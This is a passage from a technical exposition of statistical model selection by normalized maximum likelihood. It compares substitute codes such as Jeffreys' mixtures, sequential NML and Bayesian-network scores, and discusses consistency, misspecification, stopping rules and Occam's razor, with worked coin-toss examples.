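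Keeping that property can add little to the code length. Wallace and Dowe report that, for 1,000 tosses, their two-part code averages 0.25 bits more than the code for the equal-weight average of all coins, and never exceeds it by more than 1.65 bits. But the standard version does badly in another of their examples, where readings are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose centre is unknown. If ten readings, recorded to the nearest 0.001, span 0.8, then any centre within 0.1 of their midpoint fits equally well. The code still specifies the centre to the nearest 0.001, which makes it 7.6 bits longer than the code for an equal-weight average over centres. They remove this excess by first sending the span of the readings, whose distribution does not depend on the centre.

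Wallace and Dowe concede that their objection about estimates does not apply when the aim is to choose a class, which is what NML was designed for. Someone who also wants an estimate can fit the selected class separately. Grünwald and Nishant Mehta proved in 2019 that the known convergence guarantees for two-part estimates also hold for estimates that maximise a weighted likelihood, so choosing estimates from a discrete list has no advantage with respect to those guarantees.

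They also object that NML depends on data that did not occur. In their example, an experimenter plans to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, and reaches 100 successes at trial 469. An assistant then discovers that the equipment would have broken down after 500 trials. The real limit was therefore 500, which changes $C$ even though the observations are the same. Wallace and Dowe call the two complexities substantially different, but the difference is only about 0.4 bits (4.8 versus 4.4). With a planned limit of 300,000 trials, it would be 1.2 bits. The objection is sound in principle, but the change in this example would affect only a close comparison.

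### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture averages the distributions in a class, weighted by a prior $w(\theta)$, and wastes no codewords. If the prior does not depend on the sample size $n$, the mixture's forecasts of each next outcome don't either. For coin tosses, a uniform prior gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(i+2)$ on the next toss after $h$ heads in $i$ tosses.

A prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys comes much closer to NML. In large samples the likelihood has a sharp peak at the estimate $\hat\theta$, and the same approximation that gave the Fisher formula for $C$ yields

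$$\int p_\theta(x)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta \;\approx\; p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,w(\hat\theta)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n\,I(\hat\theta)}}.$$

The regret is therefore about

$$\frac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2\frac{\sqrt{I(\hat\theta)}}{w(\hat\theta)}.$$

NML has the same regret on all data, and the mixture approximates this if $w(\theta)$ is Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. Normalising the prior divides it by $\int\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$, and the regret becomes the Fisher approximation to $\log_2 C$. For coins the prior is $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$, the density that Roos used to draw biases when estimating $C$. The forecast for heads is $(h+\tfrac12)/(i+1)$, which gives 00 a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.375$, the limit of the NML values above.

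The approximation fails at the edges, where the likelihood has no complete peak. For a hundred tosses, the regret of Jeffreys' mixture is 3.65 bits if 50 are heads and 4.15 bits if all are, while NML's is always 3.72. In the limit the excess on constant sequences is half a bit. Watanabe and colleagues remove it with a prior proportional to $(\theta(1-\theta))^{\alpha-1}$, where

$$\alpha = \frac12 - \frac{\ln 2}{2\ln n}.$$

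With a hundred tosses, $\alpha$ is 0.425, and the worst regret falls to 3.82 bits. The prior now depends on $n$, but the forecasts are still as simple as before.

In classes that are not exponential families, the curvature of the log-likelihood on a particular data set can differ from its average, the Fisher information. Jeffreys' mixture can then fail to match NML's worst-case regret, even when the best-fitting parameters are away from the boundary of the parameter space. If the Fisher integral is infinite, as it is for an unrestricted normal mean, Jeffreys' prior cannot be normalised and needs the same kinds of fix as an infinite $C$.

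Wallace and Dowe find it "rather silly" for a prior to depend on the measuring instrument, as Jeffreys' prior does. An observer who stands inside a circular railway track, close to one side, can locate a train more precisely on that side. Jeffreys' prior therefore gives that side a higher probability before the observer has looked. This is a good argument against using the prior to express a belief, but a weak one against using it to imitate NML, because the weights then only determine how the code spreads its regret.

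Barron and colleagues showed in their paper on NML's Bayesian properties that, for a finite set of possible data, NML often has an exact mixture form. Coin sequences with the same number of heads have equal probability, so $n$ tosses give $n+1$ groups of sequences. We find the mixture by choosing $n+1$ biases and solving one linear equation per group for their weights. For two tosses, the biases 0, 1/2 and 1 get weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This is the random choice of coins described earlier.

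In other cases some weights are negative. The earlier class with members (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) has a uniform NML distribution, which the weights −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3 produce exactly. For example, the middle value gets −1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 1/3. No data set gets a negative probability, so the combination still gives a valid code.

Forecasting takes much less computation in this form, because each member's probability for the first few observations is easy to compute. For $n$ tosses, one sum of $n+1$ terms replaces the sum over continuations. But if the biases are evenly spaced, the weights run into the hundreds for 20 tosses and into the tens of millions for 40, so large terms have to cancel and the calculation loses accuracy. Barron and colleagues found weights for up to 40 tosses using biases spaced more closely near 0 and 1, a spacing that also suited the two-part code.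 These weights were all positive and nearly equal except at the ends.

### Predictive codes

A predictive code needs only a rule that turns the observations so far into a distribution for the next one, whereas a mixture may need a difficult integral. As shown earlier, the log losses of the forecasts add up to the code length of the whole sequence. The code is valid because the forecasts for each possible sequence multiply to give a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Summing over the last observation removes its factor, since each forecast sums to 1, and repeating this back to the first observation leaves a total of 1. With Jeffreys' rule, for example, the tosses head, head, tail have forecast probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, whose product is 1/16. The losses are 1, 0.42 and 2.58 bits, which add up to 4 bits, the code length for a probability of 1/16.

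For neural networks, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* replaces NML with a predictive code. The network predicts each new item from what it has learned so far, and the code length is the sum of the losses. Unlike NML, this calculation uses only the observed data.

Plug-in codes are the simplest predictive codes. They estimate the parameter from the past data and predict the next outcome using the distribution with that parameter. The maximum likelihood estimate can fail for coins, because after one head it gives tails probability zero. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts avoids this and gives Jeffreys' rule, which is also the prediction of a Bayesian mixture. In most classes, however, a plug-in code differs from every mixture.

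If a member of the class with $k$ parameters generates the data, coding the next observation with a good estimate from the first $i$ takes about $k/(2i)$ more nats on average than coding it with the true distribution. Over $n$ observations, these extra nats add up to about $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln n$, the same leading term as for NML.

This agreement fails when every member of the class is wrong. Suppose we forecast with normal distributions of variance $\sigma^2$, centred on the mean of the past data, but the data have variance $s^2$. After $i$ observations, the past mean has an average squared error of $s^2/i$, which adds an average of $s^2/(2\sigma^2 i)$ nats to the code length of the next observation. The total is $\tfrac12 (s^2/\sigma^2)\ln n$ instead of $\tfrac12\ln n$. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* proves a general version of this result for one-parameter classes,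 in which the excess is proportional to the true variance divided by the variance under the closest member. NML and Bayesian codes keep the usual $\tfrac12\ln n$.

The formula explains the predictive code's poor results with Poisson and geometric counts. With a mean of 8, the Poisson variance is 8 and the geometric variance is 72. If 30 counts come from a Poisson distribution, the formula adds 2.45 bits to the code length for the Poisson class but only 0.27 bits, one ninth as much, for the geometric class. The geometric class therefore starts with an advantage of about 2.2 bits because its variance is wrong.

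*Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) showed that no other estimate solves the problem as long as each forecast is a member of the class, but that making each forecast slightly wider than the chosen member does. For the normal mean, this means adding a term of order $1/i$ to the variance, much as a Bayesian forecast does to allow for uncertainty about the mean.

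### Normalising one step at a time

Sequential NML applies the idea behind NML to each forecast separately. For every possible next observation, we append it to the data so far and calculate the maximised likelihood of the extended sequence. Dividing these numbers by their sum gives the forecast. After one head, the extended sequences 11 and 10 have maximised likelihoods of 1 and 1/4, so the forecast for another head is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probabilities of heads and tails are in the ratio

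$$(h+1)\left(1+\tfrac1h\right)^{h} \;:\; (t+1)\left(1+\tfrac1t\right)^{t},$$

where the power counts as 1 if $h$ or $t$ is zero. The sum has only as many terms as there are possible next observations. For linear regression with normal errors it becomes an integral, for which Rissanen and Roos derived an explicit formula.

Sequential NML gives the same distribution as NML for two tosses but not for three, where its probabilities depend on the order of the tosses. For example, 110 gets a probability of 0.0516 and 101 gets 0.0500. Its worst regret for three tosses is 1.57 bits, compared with 1.53 for NML. Rissanen and Roos cite a regret bound of $\tfrac12\ln(n+1)+\tfrac12$ nats for any sequence, which is 4.05 bits for a hundred tosses.

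Rissanen and Roos argue that the worst regret is not the best guide for compression, because large savings are possible only on lopsided sequences. Sequential NML is especially good on these, coding thirty heads in a row in 2.71 bits, compared with 2.92 for NML, 3.29 for Jeffreys' mixture and 4.95 for the equal-weight average. The equal-weight average has the lowest regret of the four when 15 of 30 tosses are heads, but no code in the class compresses such a sequence much.

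Watanabe and colleagues tried normalising over the last 10, 100 or 1,000 tosses instead of the last one. Longer blocks brought the regret on the alternating sequence 1010… closer to NML's, but the gap still widened as the sequence grew. Each extra step in the block also multiplies the amount of computation by the number of categories.

A similarly named variant normalises only the probability of the new observation under the refitted parameter, rather than the likelihood of the whole extended sequence. For coins, it gives the same forecasts as the equal-weight average, and so has the same much higher regret on constant sequences.

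### Scores for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes how several variables depend on one another. Each variable has arrows leading to it from its parents, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of their values. Choosing the arrows is a model selection problem, but computing $C$ exactly for a general network requires summing over all possible data sets.

In *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models*, Roos, Silander and colleagues normalise each variable separately. Suppose we record whether ten people smoke and whether they have a cough, and draw an arrow from smoking to coughing. We encode the smoking column with the NML code for ten coin tosses. Then we divide the coughing column into smokers and non-smokers and encode each part with its own NML code. A receiver who decodes the smoking column first can divide the coughing column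 in the same way, so the factorised score is a valid code length.

Roos and colleagues generated 1,800 random networks and tried to recover each from its data. They compared their factorised score with BIC and with two settings of the standard Bayesian score. Their samples had 1,000 observations or more, and at those sizes recovery was practical only for the smallest networks, which had five variables. The factorised score did best with the smaller samples, and the differences between the scores shrank as the data increased.

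A drawback is that the score depends on the direction of an arrow even when reversing it leaves the model class unchanged. An arrow from smoking to coughing and one from coughing to smoking both allow every joint distribution of the two variables. If five of the ten people smoke and one has a cough, the factorised regret is 2.22 + 1.81 + 1.81 = 5.84 bits with the arrow from smoking, and 2.22 + 2.16 + 1 = 5.38 bits with the arrow from coughing.

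Silander, Leppä-aho and colleagues corrected this in *Quotient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Learning Bayesian Network Structures* (2018). For each variable, they treat every combination of its value and its parents' values as one category and calculate the NML probability of the resulting column. They then divide this by the NML probability of the parents' column, calculated the same way. In the example, the smoking terms cancel and leave the NML probability for four categories, with a regret of 5.25 bits in either direction.

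The quotient score equals exact NML if the variables form separate groups with an arrow between every two members of a group. This condition holds for 13 of the 25 possible networks on three variables, but only 501 of the 29,281 on five. For other networks, the quotients need not sum to 1 over all data tables, so the score may not be a code length.

In tests on data from five well-known networks, the quotient score had the best average rank for recovering the arrows with samples above 300, and never the worst. Silander and colleagues also measured prediction on 20 real data sets, ranking four methods from 1 (best) to 4. The last column gives the average number of parameters in networks learned from 36 rows of the wine data:

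| Score | Average rank for prediction | Parameters, wine data |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised NML | 2.10 | 807 |
| Quotient NML | 2.37 | 205 |
| BIC | 2.57 | 70 |
| Bayesian score | 2.95 | 16,521 |

Factorised NML predicted best on average, while quotient NML chose a simpler network than factorised NML on 19 of the 20 data sets. The networks chosen by the Bayesian score used Bayesian estimates for their probability tables, while the others used sequential NML, so the ranks reflect both the score and the estimation method. Silander, Roos and Myllymäki (2009) had already found, in *Locally Minimax Optimal Predictive Modeling with Bayesian Networks*, that NML-based estimates for these tables compared favourably with Bayesian ones in prediction.

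### Choosing a substitute

For coins we can compare the worst regrets directly. The two-part code in the table uses the biases 0, 1/2 and 1 for two tosses and the eleven unevenly spaced biases for a hundred:

| Code | Probability of 00 and of 11 | Probability of 01 and of 10 | Worst regret, 2 tosses | Worst regret, 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.32 bits | 3.72 bits |
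| Sequential NML | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.32 bits | at most 4.05 bits |
| Jeffreys' mixture | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.42 bits | 4.15 bits |
| Equal-weight average | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.58 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Two-part code | 0.333 | 0.083 | 1.58 bits | 5.18 bits |

For two tosses, the two-part code is never shorter than the equal-weight average, and it is one bit longer on 01 and 10. However, both have the same worst-case regret.

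If $n$ is fixed and $C$ is finite and available, NML needs no substitute. If $n$ is unknown or $C$ is unavailable, Jeffreys' mixture is the default for a smooth class with a finite Fisher integral. When the mixture's integral is too hard to compute but refitting the model is easy, sequential NML is the closest replacement, provided the sum or integral at each step is manageable. A plug-in code is the practical choice for large models such as neural networks. For small classes that may all be wrong, the plug-in forecasts should be widened before the classes are compared, because otherwise a class may score better for having too large a variance. Two-part codes suit users who want to report one parameter value with a sensible precision. For Bayesian networks, the factorised score did better in tests of prediction, and the quotient score did better at finding a simple structure.

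Where possible, a comparison should use the same type of code for every class, and the winning class's lead should be large relative to the difference between the substitute and NML on similar data. For a hundred coin tosses, Jeffreys' mixture is always within 0.43 bits of NML. The equal-weight average is 2.9 bits longer than NML if all the tosses are heads, but about 0.7 bits shorter if roughly half are. With 61 heads, the equal-weight average gives the class of all coins a lead of 0.5 bits over the fair coin, whereas NML and Jeffreys' mixture narrowly favour the fair coin.

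## How far to trust the selected class

Comparing code lengths always produces a winner, even if every candidate is poor. For the tosses 0101010101, the class of all coins needs 12.22 bits, about two more than writing the tosses out directly, but it would still beat a class that needs 13. Checking whether the winning class compresses the data at all is therefore a useful first step.

### Finding the true class

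NML is consistent when choosing from a finite list of the usual kinds of model class, so with enough data it settles on the smallest class that contains the true distribution, if any does. Grünwald and Navarro note that Bayesian selection is also consistent. AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, are not consistent.

The comparison between the fair coin and the class of all coins shows why. If the coin is biased, the saving from fitting the bias eventually exceeds the complexity. If the coin is fair, fitting the bias still saves a little by chance. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums stray from their mean, this saving keeps returning to about $\ln\ln n$ nats but in the long run goes no higher. The complexity grows faster than that, so NML eventually selects the fair coin permanently. AIC's penalty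 stays at 1 nat, so AIC keeps switching back to the class of all coins, however long the tossing continues.

The consistency guarantee does not specify a sample size, and *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* warns that consistency does not ensure good performance in finite samples. If a coin has bias 0.51, NML selects the larger class, which contains all coins, in only 2 per cent of experiments with 1,000 tosses, 13 per cent with 10,000 and 99.8 per cent with 100,000. Selecting the smaller class is therefore weak evidence that the extra parameter has no effect. A user can simulate data with the smallest effect that would matter and count how often NML selects the larger class.

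For an infinite list of classes, the guarantee covers only "almost all" distributions in each class, and the fair coin can be an exception. Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields proved in 2000 that MDL selection among Markov chains of every order fails when the tosses come from a fair coin. Suppose we score each order with a separate Jeffreys' mixture for each context (each possible run of preceding tosses) and use one bit for each of the opening tosses. A chain of order 25 has 33 million parameters, one for each context. A sequence of 1,000 fair tosses almost never repeats a context of that length, and in a new context the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the chain's code length is exactly 1,000 bits. The class of all coins typically needs about 1,005 bits because the bias is treated as unknown, so MDL prefers the order-25 chain.

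Including the bits that name the order only postpones this failure to tens of millions of tosses. Setting a fixed upper limit on the order prevents it, as does listing the fair coin as its own class with the shortest name.

### Finding the best predictor

A false model class can forecast better than a true one. If a coin has bias $\tfrac12 + d$, forecasting each toss with probability 1/2 gives an expected log loss about $2d^2$ nats higher than forecasting with the true bias. Using the proportion of heads in $n$ earlier tosses gives a loss about $1/(2n)$ nats higher on average. The fair coin therefore forecasts better whenever $d$ is below $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 0.016 for 1,000 tosses. If the bias is 0.51, NML usually selects the fair coin at that sample size, and this class gives better forecasts even though it is false.

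However, NML keeps selecting the fair coin for too long. It usually misses a bias for which the total saving, $2nd^2$, is less than the complexity of about $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats. The excess code length of its forecasts can then reach $\ln n/(2n)$ nats per toss, which is $\ln n$ times the excess from estimating the bias. AIC avoids this factor because its penalty does not grow with $n$, but this also makes it inconsistent. Statisticians call this conflict the AIC-BIC dilemma.

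To see its size, suppose we select a class from 1,000 tosses and then forecast the next 1,000, using the observed proportion of heads if we selected the class of all coins. The table gives the average number of bits lost in total, compared with someone who knows the bias:

| True bias | Selection by NML | Selection by AIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 0.54 | 2.96 bits | 1.07 bits |
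| 0.60 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no consistent method can match the best predictive methods in every such situation, and that averaging the classes' forecasts does not remove the conflict.

A similar difference appears when none of the classes contains the truth but they can approximate it as closely as we like, as polynomials can a smooth curve. All the methods choose higher degrees as the data accumulate, but according to Grünwald and Navarro, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation approach the best predictions faster by a logarithmic factor. AIC can fail badly if the curve has jumps, or if the number of classes with $d$ parameters grows exponentially with $d$, as it does in variable selection. NML still tends to converge in those cases. Someone who only wants forecasts from a few smooth classes therefore has good reason to prefer AIC or cross-validation.

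van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, trace the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. A rich class forecasts badly at first, while it learns its parameters, and these early losses stay in its total. For a coin with bias 0.54, the class of all coins forecasts the next toss better than the fair coin after about 160 tosses. Its total code length does not typically catch up until about 1,180. In between, the shorter code belongs to the class that now forecasts worse.

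Their remedy is the switch distribution. Let $p_0$ be the universal distribution for the smaller class and $p_1$ the one for the larger. The switch distribution forecasts with $p_0$ before observation $s$ and with $p_1$ from then on, and averages over $s$:

$$p_{\text{switch}}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{1}{s(s+1)}\; p_0(x_1,\ldots,x_{s-1})\; p_1(x_s,\ldots,x_n \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{s-1}).$$

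This replaces $p_1$ as the representative of the larger class, while $p_0$ still represents the smaller one. The sum is at least as large as any of its terms, so the code is at most $\log_2 s(s+1)$ bits longer than the code that switches at the best point $s$.

For 10,000 observations, the switch adds at most 26.6 bits to the code length. In Roos and Zou's example with four symbols, Markov chains of order 5 have a complexity about 3,000 bits higher than chains of order 4 at that sample size, so a well-timed switch can save far more bits than it adds. For coins, the early losses are only a few bits, and this version of the switch adds more bits than it saves.

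van Erven and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, selection and prediction with the switch distribution are consistent and also converge at the optimal rate. This does not contradict Yang's theorem, because their rates concern losses added up over the whole sequence. For a single forecast, a factor of order $\ln\ln n$ can remain, which is much smaller than $\ln n$.

In a published reply, *Discussion on the paper*, Murray suggests that hierarchical modelling might avoid the problem without switching. For example, a second-order Markov chain for text could start from the first-order forecasts and depart from them only as evidence accumulates.

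### When every class is wrong

One guarantee for NML does not assume a true distribution. If there are finitely many candidate classes, and the best member of one keeps a lower average loss per observation than the best member of any other, by a margin that does not shrink to zero, NML selects that class in all large enough samples. Grünwald and Navarro stress that this holds even when the data are deterministic, or contain rounding and entry errors that make them untypical of every candidate.

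This guarantee fails when the list is infinite. Grünwald and John Langford constructed classification problems in which MDL and Bayesian selection keep choosing a poor class no matter how much data they get. In a similar example, we want to label messages as spam or not, using an endless list of yes-or-no features. Half the messages are easy, and every feature matches their label. On the hard half, feature 1 matches the label three times out of four, while every other feature is a fair coin toss. Each class uses one feature to predict the label and has an unknown error rate as its parameter.

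Feature 1 is the best choice and is wrong on one message in eight. Its total code length for 1,000 messages is about 550 bits, including its name and complexity. But among the first $2^{500}$ or so features, there is typically one that matches all 500 hard messages by luck. An efficient code can name it in about 519 bits, and its complexity brings the total to 524. MDL therefore selects this useless feature, which will be wrong on a quarter of new messages. With more messages, MDL selects a different useless feature, by a larger margin.

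The earlier bound on rival codes does not prevent this, because it covers only comparisons with the true distribution. A code based on that distribution would treat the easy messages, on which all features agree, separately and need only about 406 bits. The lucky feature needs far more, but it is selected as long as its total is lower than that of every other class on the list. If there were a million features with names of equal length, a useless one would typically give the shortest code until about 200 messages had been seen, and feature 1 would give the shortest code after that.

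*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports such behaviour in ordinary linear regression. The standard model assumes that the errors have the same variance everywhere, but in the simulated data the variance differed between observations. As the sample grew, the Bayesian posterior shifted to models with more and more parameters. Grünwald calls such failures "a bit ironic", since MDL was designed to work even when none of the candidates is the true distribution.

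Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, usually below 1. This multiplies the bits used to encode the data by $\eta$ but doesn't change the bits used to encode names. In the spam example, $\eta = 0.9$ lowers feature 1's score to 495 bits and leaves the lucky feature at 524, so feature 1 wins.

The right learning rate depends on how the classes are wrong, which the user does not know. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose it from the data, using SafeBayes. For each learning rate, SafeBayes measures how well single distributions drawn from the resulting posterior would have forecast each next observation. An average of many distributions can forecast well even if each one forecasts badly, and this test can reveal when that happens. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the results on their data as "quite encouraging".

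With a low learning rate, a correct class needs more data before it is selected. At $\eta = \tfrac12$, for example, a sample carries roughly the weight of one half its size. The score is also no longer an ordinary code length. Grünwald and van Ommen developed the method for Bayesian inference, but Grünwald and Mehta's 2019 results suggest that it should work for MDL more generally.

Testing on fresh data is a simpler safeguard. The lucky feature makes no errors on the 1,000 messages used for selection but about ten on the next 40. In a regression, a plot of the residuals against each predictor can reveal unequal variances before anyone compares classes.

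Some reported failures of MDL have other causes. Grünwald attributes many of them to using the Fisher information formula on samples that are too small, or to setting arbitrary limits on the parameters. He also cites Viswanathan and colleagues, who pointed out in 1999 that a failure reported by Kearns and colleagues disappears with a more reasonable code.

### The stopping rule

The normaliser depends on the plan for collecting the data, so changing the plan can change the selected class. For example, ten tosses might give eight heads, with the second tail on the last toss. If the plan was to toss ten times, $C$ is 4.66 and the code length for the class of all coins is 9.44 bits. This is less than the fair coin's 10 bits, so we select the class of all coins. If the plan was instead to stop at the second tail, or after 10,000 tosses at the latest, $C$ is 7.16 and the code length for the class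 rises to 10.06 bits, so we select the fair coin.

This conflicts with the likelihood principle, the view that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood. The likelihood is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$ under both plans, so supporters of the principle see no reason why the experimenter's intentions should change what we infer about a coin from ten tosses.

A defender of NML can reply that a code needs codewords for all possible data sets, and the second plan allows many more data sets. The worst-case guarantee is also undefined until we specify which data sets are possible. These points explain why the NML code length depends on the plan, but they give no reason to reject the likelihood principle. Someone who accepts the principle should use a Bayesian mixture whose prior does not depend on the plan, and give up the smallest worst-case regret. With equal weight on all biases,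 the ten tosses take 8.95 bits under either plan. Jeffreys' prior would not work because it is based on the Fisher information, which is an average over possible data and changes with the plan.

Everyone else can recalculate $C$ under each stopping rule the experimenter might have followed. In the example, changing the stopping rule adds 0.62 bits, which would not overturn a lead of several bits.

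An experimenter might watch the scores and stop as soon as the preferred class is ahead. For a mixture with a fixed prior, the betting interpretation bounds the chance that this produces a large but misleading lead. If the coin is fair, bets at even odds are a fair game, and the chance that a gambler's capital ever reaches $2^k$ times its starting value is at most $2^{-k}$. A lead of $k$ bits corresponds to multiplying the capital by $2^k$, so the chance that the mixture is ever ten bits ahead of the fair coin is less than one in a thousand, whenever the experimenter stops.

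NML scores recalculated after each toss do not correspond to a single betting strategy, so this argument does not apply to them directly. But for coin tosses, the NML code is never more than half a bit shorter than the code based on Jeffreys' mixture, so the chance that the NML code is ever $k$ bits ahead is at most 1.42 times $2^{-k}$.

### Objections from decision theory

Grünwald and Navarro object to the unexplained penalty in Karabatsos and Walker's 2006 paper, *On the normalized maximum likelihood and Bayesian decision theory*, and also question the decision problem from which it derives NML. In the limit used in the derivation, the prior gives all its probability to distributions that always produce a single value. The derivation also values each class by its best-fitting member, which favours large classes and makes a separate penalty necessary. Standard Bayesian comparison needs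 no such penalty because it averages over the members of a class.

Karabatsos and Walker also point out that NML sometimes agrees with Bayesian selection under Jeffreys' prior, which they say implicitly assumes that one of the classes is true. Grünwald and Navarro reply, as they did to the argument from the derivation, that the minimax proof needs no such assumption. Karabatsos and Walker later published a rejoinder.

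Decision theory raises a more serious difficulty about the loss, which Grünwald and Navarro themselves call a "weak spot". The class that forecasts best under the logarithmic loss need not be best for the user's purpose. Suppose one forecaster always assigns probability 0.51 to the outcome that occurs, while another assigns it 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.01 otherwise. The first never guesses wrong but loses 0.97 bits per forecast, while the second guesses wrong one time in ten but loses only 0.68 bits on average. A user who wants to avoid wrong guesses should also compare the classes by their errors on new data.

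### What the score says about Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations. NML supports a version of it that withstands the objection, raised by critics such as Webb and Domingos, that the world is too complicated for simple models to be true.

Every data set whose maximised likelihood is at least $2^{-L}$ contributes at least that much to $C$, so there are at most $C \cdot 2^L$ of them. For 100 tosses and the class of all coins, $C$ is 13.21. The best-fitting coin therefore gives a code length of 80 bits or less for at most $13.21 \cdot 2^{80}$ of the $2^{100}$ sequences, or about one in 79,000. If the observed sequence is one of these, the good fit is unlikely to be an accident of fair tossing.

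Grünwald uses this limit to defend simple classes. Suppose the true curve is an exponential and we fit a second-degree polynomial to a small sample. The polynomial is false, but the class is small compared with the set of possible data patterns, so its error on the sample is probably close to its error on future data. We have no such assurance if we search over all polynomials. A simple class is therefore preferable for small samples, even if a much richer class contains the truth. De Rooij adds that we can learn from limited data only if the truth is simple or has a simple approximation.

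The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion about statistical learning theory, which studies guarantees for methods of prediction. A simpler class has better guarantees, but they are only relative to the best rule in that class. Judging whether the class contains a good rule takes prior knowledge.

Grünwald's defence also requires past and future data to come from the same source, and we cannot test this with the score. One rival to the class of all coins contains coins with bias $\theta$ for the first 1,000 tosses and $1-\theta$ afterwards. On the first 1,000 tosses the two classes contain the same distributions, so they have the same normaliser and the same code length for every sequence. If 700 of those tosses are heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.7 under the first class and about 0.3 under the second. NML gives no reason to choose between the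 classes, so we have to rely on what we know about coins.
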